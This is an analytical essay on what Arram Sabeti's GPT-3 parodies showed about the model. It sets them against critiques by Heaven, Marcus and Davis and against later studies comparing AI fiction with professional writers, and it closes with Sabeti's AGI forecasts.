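GPT-3 was most dependable at following a format. The detective screenplay in Sabeti's first GPT-3 post starts with the place, the time of day and the furniture, and then mostly describes what a camera would see. In the flux capacitor manual, the "time" knob is number 6 whenever its number appears, even though the text is long.

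Most of the voices are recognisable too. Lovecraft's is the weakest. "Blood Song" opens in his style but soon reads like a fan's complaint on an internet forum.

GPT-3 could also return to a joke. In the interview, Kanye West dodges a question about foreign policy by bringing up Kim Kardashian's bottom. He gives a plain answer about abortion, then uses the same dodge for a question about climate change. The serious answer in between makes the repetition funnier.

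All nine texts came from one model with the same parameters, and other testers got it to produce other kinds of text. In *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, Will Douglas Heaven described how the web developer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to produce web page code from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon".

### Faults that a joke can absorb

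After three sentences, the press release turns into a list that starts at number 2, and the word "Advertisement" appears three times, each on its own line. Websites put that word where an advert goes, so GPT-3 had presumably learned it from saved web pages and was continuing a humour site's article.

The interview ends with "No, you're not" and "Yes, I am" three times. Each repetition becomes part of the text that GPT-3 continues from, which makes another repetition more likely. Sabeti saw the same pattern in the San Francisco comedy routine, where he counted 68 comparisons of the city to excrement, and called the pattern "a self reinforcing cycle".

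The essays have worse problems. The Mars essay suggests selling colonists air conditioners as well as water from Martian rivers, although the average temperature there is about −60°C. The free-speech essay argues that if shouting "fire" were illegal, people who smelled smoke would keep quiet, and so theatres would never burn down. This confuses a fire with the report of a fire. A human writer might have made the argument absurd on purpose, but the essay never uses it that way. It ends by requiring people to have seen a fire before they shout, which is close to the rule it rejects at the start.

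The manual contradicts itself as well. The flux capacitor takes about 30 minutes to warm up, but its time circuits are ready after 15 seconds. It has a function that shortens a journey through time, but the traveller can't use this function in time travel mode.

In a follow-up post on GPT-3, Sabeti explained why comedy suited the model, quoting a rule that "any violation of continuity, logic, physics, or common sense" is acceptable if it gets a big enough laugh. A reader of a parody mainly wants to recognise the voice and be amused, so a mistake can pass as another joke. The chicken in the manual's list of spare parts, for example, is one of its best lines, whether or not it was a mistake.

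Sabeti's samples are good evidence that GPT-3 could parody many kinds of writing, but much weaker evidence that it could write serious versions of them. He listed technical manuals among the things GPT-3 could write, but his only example is for a machine that doesn't exist, so nobody could check the instructions. A real manual has to work for someone who follows it, and one wrong warm-up time could break the machine or hurt its owner. Similarly, an essay that gives advice fails if the facts behind the advice are false.

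### Rhyme and long stories

Sabeti didn't complain about GPT-3's rhymes until he reached the Dr. Seuss poems, but the weakness was already visible in the first post, where the Taylor Swift song opens with four lines ending in "glasses", "eyes", "screaming" and "hair".

Gwern Branwen blamed GPT-3's trouble with rhyme on its tokens. GPT-3 receives each token as a code number that doesn't show the letters inside it. Two words that rhyme can have unrelated codes, so the model has to learn from examples, pair by pair, which words rhyme. Branwen's tests gave this idea some support, because GPT-3 got better at anagrams when spaces between the letters made each letter a separate token. But writing out the sounds of words in a phonetic alphabet did not make it rhyme fluently, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Branwen usually blamed failures on the prompt, but expected that no prompt would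 fix this one.

Another problem was that long stories could exceed GPT-3's token limit. While making "The Eye of Thuban", Sabeti reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,000 words according to the error message. From then on he had to delete text from the top of the story to add more at the bottom. He thought this was probably why the story drifted from science fiction towards fantasy.

The finished story is well over 2,000 words long, and it drifts noticeably. The prompt describes a galaxy of intelligent ships with billions of people living on them, but no such ship appears. The Eye of Thuban is a jewel in chapter 4 and a place in chapter 5. In chapter 7, a man with branches growing out of his skin tells the heroine, Vega, that she is the Eye.

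The context window can't explain every inconsistency, though. In chapter 1, Vega is visiting another world, yet her home planet has no starships, and the story never explains how she left. GPT-3 still had the whole chapter in its context window when it wrote that. A larger window would have kept the opening available for longer, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the model used it well.

### Was it cut and paste?

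Heaven thought that even GPT-3's successes read "more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions" and compared the model to a scrapbook of snippets from the internet.

His own article contains a good counterexample. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 a title about Twitter, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It". The model continued with a sentence calling Twitter the last form of social life that still interested Londoners. Jerome died in 1927, so GPT-3 could not have copied this from his books and instead combined his style with a modern subject.

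The criticism is more damaging if the snippets were large. If GPT-3 was joining whole sentences, its range came from other people's work, but a lot of human writing could also be described as joining words and short phrases.

Sabeti's search for about a dozen phrases from "The Eye of Thuban" suggests that GPT-3 didn't copy whole sentences, but it was a small check. An exact search would also miss a reworded sentence or a borrowed plot, and Sabeti said the story was "full of tropes". At least one phrase in the first post, about dead Cthulhu dreaming in his house, does come almost word for word from Lovecraft. But it is at the start of "Blood Song", so Sabeti may have typed it as part of the prompt.

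Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called the hype "way too much" and said that GPT-3 sometimes made "very silly mistakes". He was responding to the general excitement, not to Sabeti. His company was about to sell access to the model, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

### Grape juice and bathing suits

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the founder of Robust.AI, made the most detailed early criticism. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, they argued that the model wrote fluently about a world it barely understood.

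They wrote the openings of short everyday stories and had GPT-3 continue them. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In two other stories, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court, and a host whose table was too wide for a doorway cut the door in half.

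*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full results. Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests, trying most of the openings at temperatures of both zero and 0.7, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the openings to be difficult, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any that the game handled well and did not record how many.

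The six examples in Marcus and Davis's magazine article are all failures. Their full list includes a sensible answer, in which the host with the wide table takes it apart at the other setting. So Marcus and Davis chose failures much as Sabeti chose successes, but unlike him, they also published the rest of their outputs.

They expected people to object that a different prompt would have worked, so they tested this themselves. When they introduced the grape juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the possible answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", though a random guess would be right half the time. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will give the right answer. Sabeti's hard-drive question had the same problem.

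The tests are relevant to fiction because every prompt was a small story, though they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Marcus and Davis accepted that GPT-3 could produce "entertaining surrealist fiction", which is close to what Sabeti had shown. Realistic fiction is harder because readers will notice if grape juice kills a character for no reason.

In 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger whose style GPT-3 had imitated for Sabeti, retried six of the failed openings on a newer version of the model and got four clearly correct answers. Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 examples on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. However, they graded strictly, failing one answer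 only because it suggested that a diner without a soup spoon might ask for a fork, and they agreed that the answers had become much less bizarre.

### Counting errors in ordinary output

Marcus and Davis were looking for failures. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues instead compared errors in ordinary GPT-3 output with those in human writing. They had GPT-3 and three smaller models each write a paragraph continuing the first sentences of news articles. Ten trained readers then marked the problems in each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

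GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than the smaller models and was less often incoherent. Its extra size brought no further improvement in arithmetic, grammar or staying on the subject. The human paragraphs had fewer errors of most kinds, but readers more often found them too technical or needed to look something up.

GPT-3's error rate depended heavily on the settings. When the software always took the most probable token, GPT-3's paragraphs had more errors than those of the larger GPT-2 model. With a frequency penalty added, the amount of text that readers marked as wrong fell to about the human level. This result applies only to short passages, because a single paragraph is too short to show the drift Sabeti found in his story.

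### AI fiction against professional writers

More recent experiments have compared AI with skilled writers on a task very similar to Sabeti's original one, imitating a named author. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative-writing programmes, compete with three AI models. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, none of them their own, without knowing which were by AI.

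When the models worked from a prompt, these expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. GPT-3 had impressed people by imitating authors without extra training, but the experts in this experiment favored the AI passages only after it. The fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a companion paper.

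By contrast, the companion paper reports that general readers preferred the AI passages for writing quality even when the models had only a prompt. But these readers hardly agreed with one another, while the experts agreed moderately well. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all date from 2024, so current models might do better with a prompt alone.

Researchers at Villanova University tested three complete short stories by humans and three AI versions of them on 1,682 readers, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Imperatrice's *Les lecteurs croient préférer les auteurs humains, mais notent mieux ChatGPT* (2026), which apparently describes the same study, reports that readers found ChatGPT's stories more gripping and better written. Part of that preference disappeared when a label identified the stories as AI work. The large number of readers makes the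 ratings of these six stories fairly precise, but three pairs can't represent fiction in general. The AI also started from stories people had already written.

Neither experiment tested a novel. The companion paper states that models could not yet sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help, but its experiment did not test this, and the models it refers to are now old. The limit on text length that Sabeti met has mostly gone, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in a million tokens, but this doesn't show whether a model can use all that text to write a good novel.

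Stories that are good individually can still be too similar to each other. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite earlier studies in which using AI for creative work made the results less diverse as a group. Davis and Marcus found a small example in 2022, when they and Alexander separately ran the story about the lawyer's bathing suit. The first 15 words of the two answers were the same except for "court attire" in one and "attire for court" in the other. The original GPT-3 seems to have varied more. Sabeti's 20 story openings under one title include a robbery, a police patrol and a space station. Someone who asks for one story may never notice the similarity, but a magazine editor reading hundreds of submissions would.

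### "Full AGI might not be too far away"

Sabeti's forecast about AGI has no date or definition and is hedged with "might", so no event so far could have proved it wrong. People could bet on a more specific forecast, such as that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by a certain year.

Progress since 2020 has still made the remark look better. By December 2026, GPT-3's successors can complete long software tasks and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Marcus and Davis's doubt that GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI has held up less well than their warning not to trust its answers. Altman's description of GPT-3 as "just a very early glimpse" has held up well. But nine short parodies were weak evidence for any of this. The better reason to take the idea seriously was that one model had learned so many abilities from predicting text.

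Sabeti wrote about AI again in a Twitter thread on 2 April 2023, which survives in a copy on the aggregator Upcarta. "I'm scared of AGI," Sabeti (2023) wrote, and disclosed that he had invested in two AGI companies, which he did not name. He said that he was friends with dozens of researchers at the leading laboratories and that almost all of them were worried. He cited a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

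The thread was more specific than the 2020 post, but still imprecise. Sabeti expected superintelligence "in our lifetimes" and joked that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "two paperclips and a ball of yarn away from being AGI". He said that he trusted the large laboratories less than before and that government intervention could be warranted. Because of his investments, he stood to gain financially if people believed that AGI was near, but he had less to gain from calling for regulation. He defended the investments by saying that both companies focused explicitly on safety.

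He also recalled telling people 10 or 15 years earlier, well before the first post, that he was worried about AI. In that post, he called GPT-3's writing "hilarious and frightening" in the sentence just before the AGI remark. Readers who took the remark as pure enthusiasm may have missed his worry.
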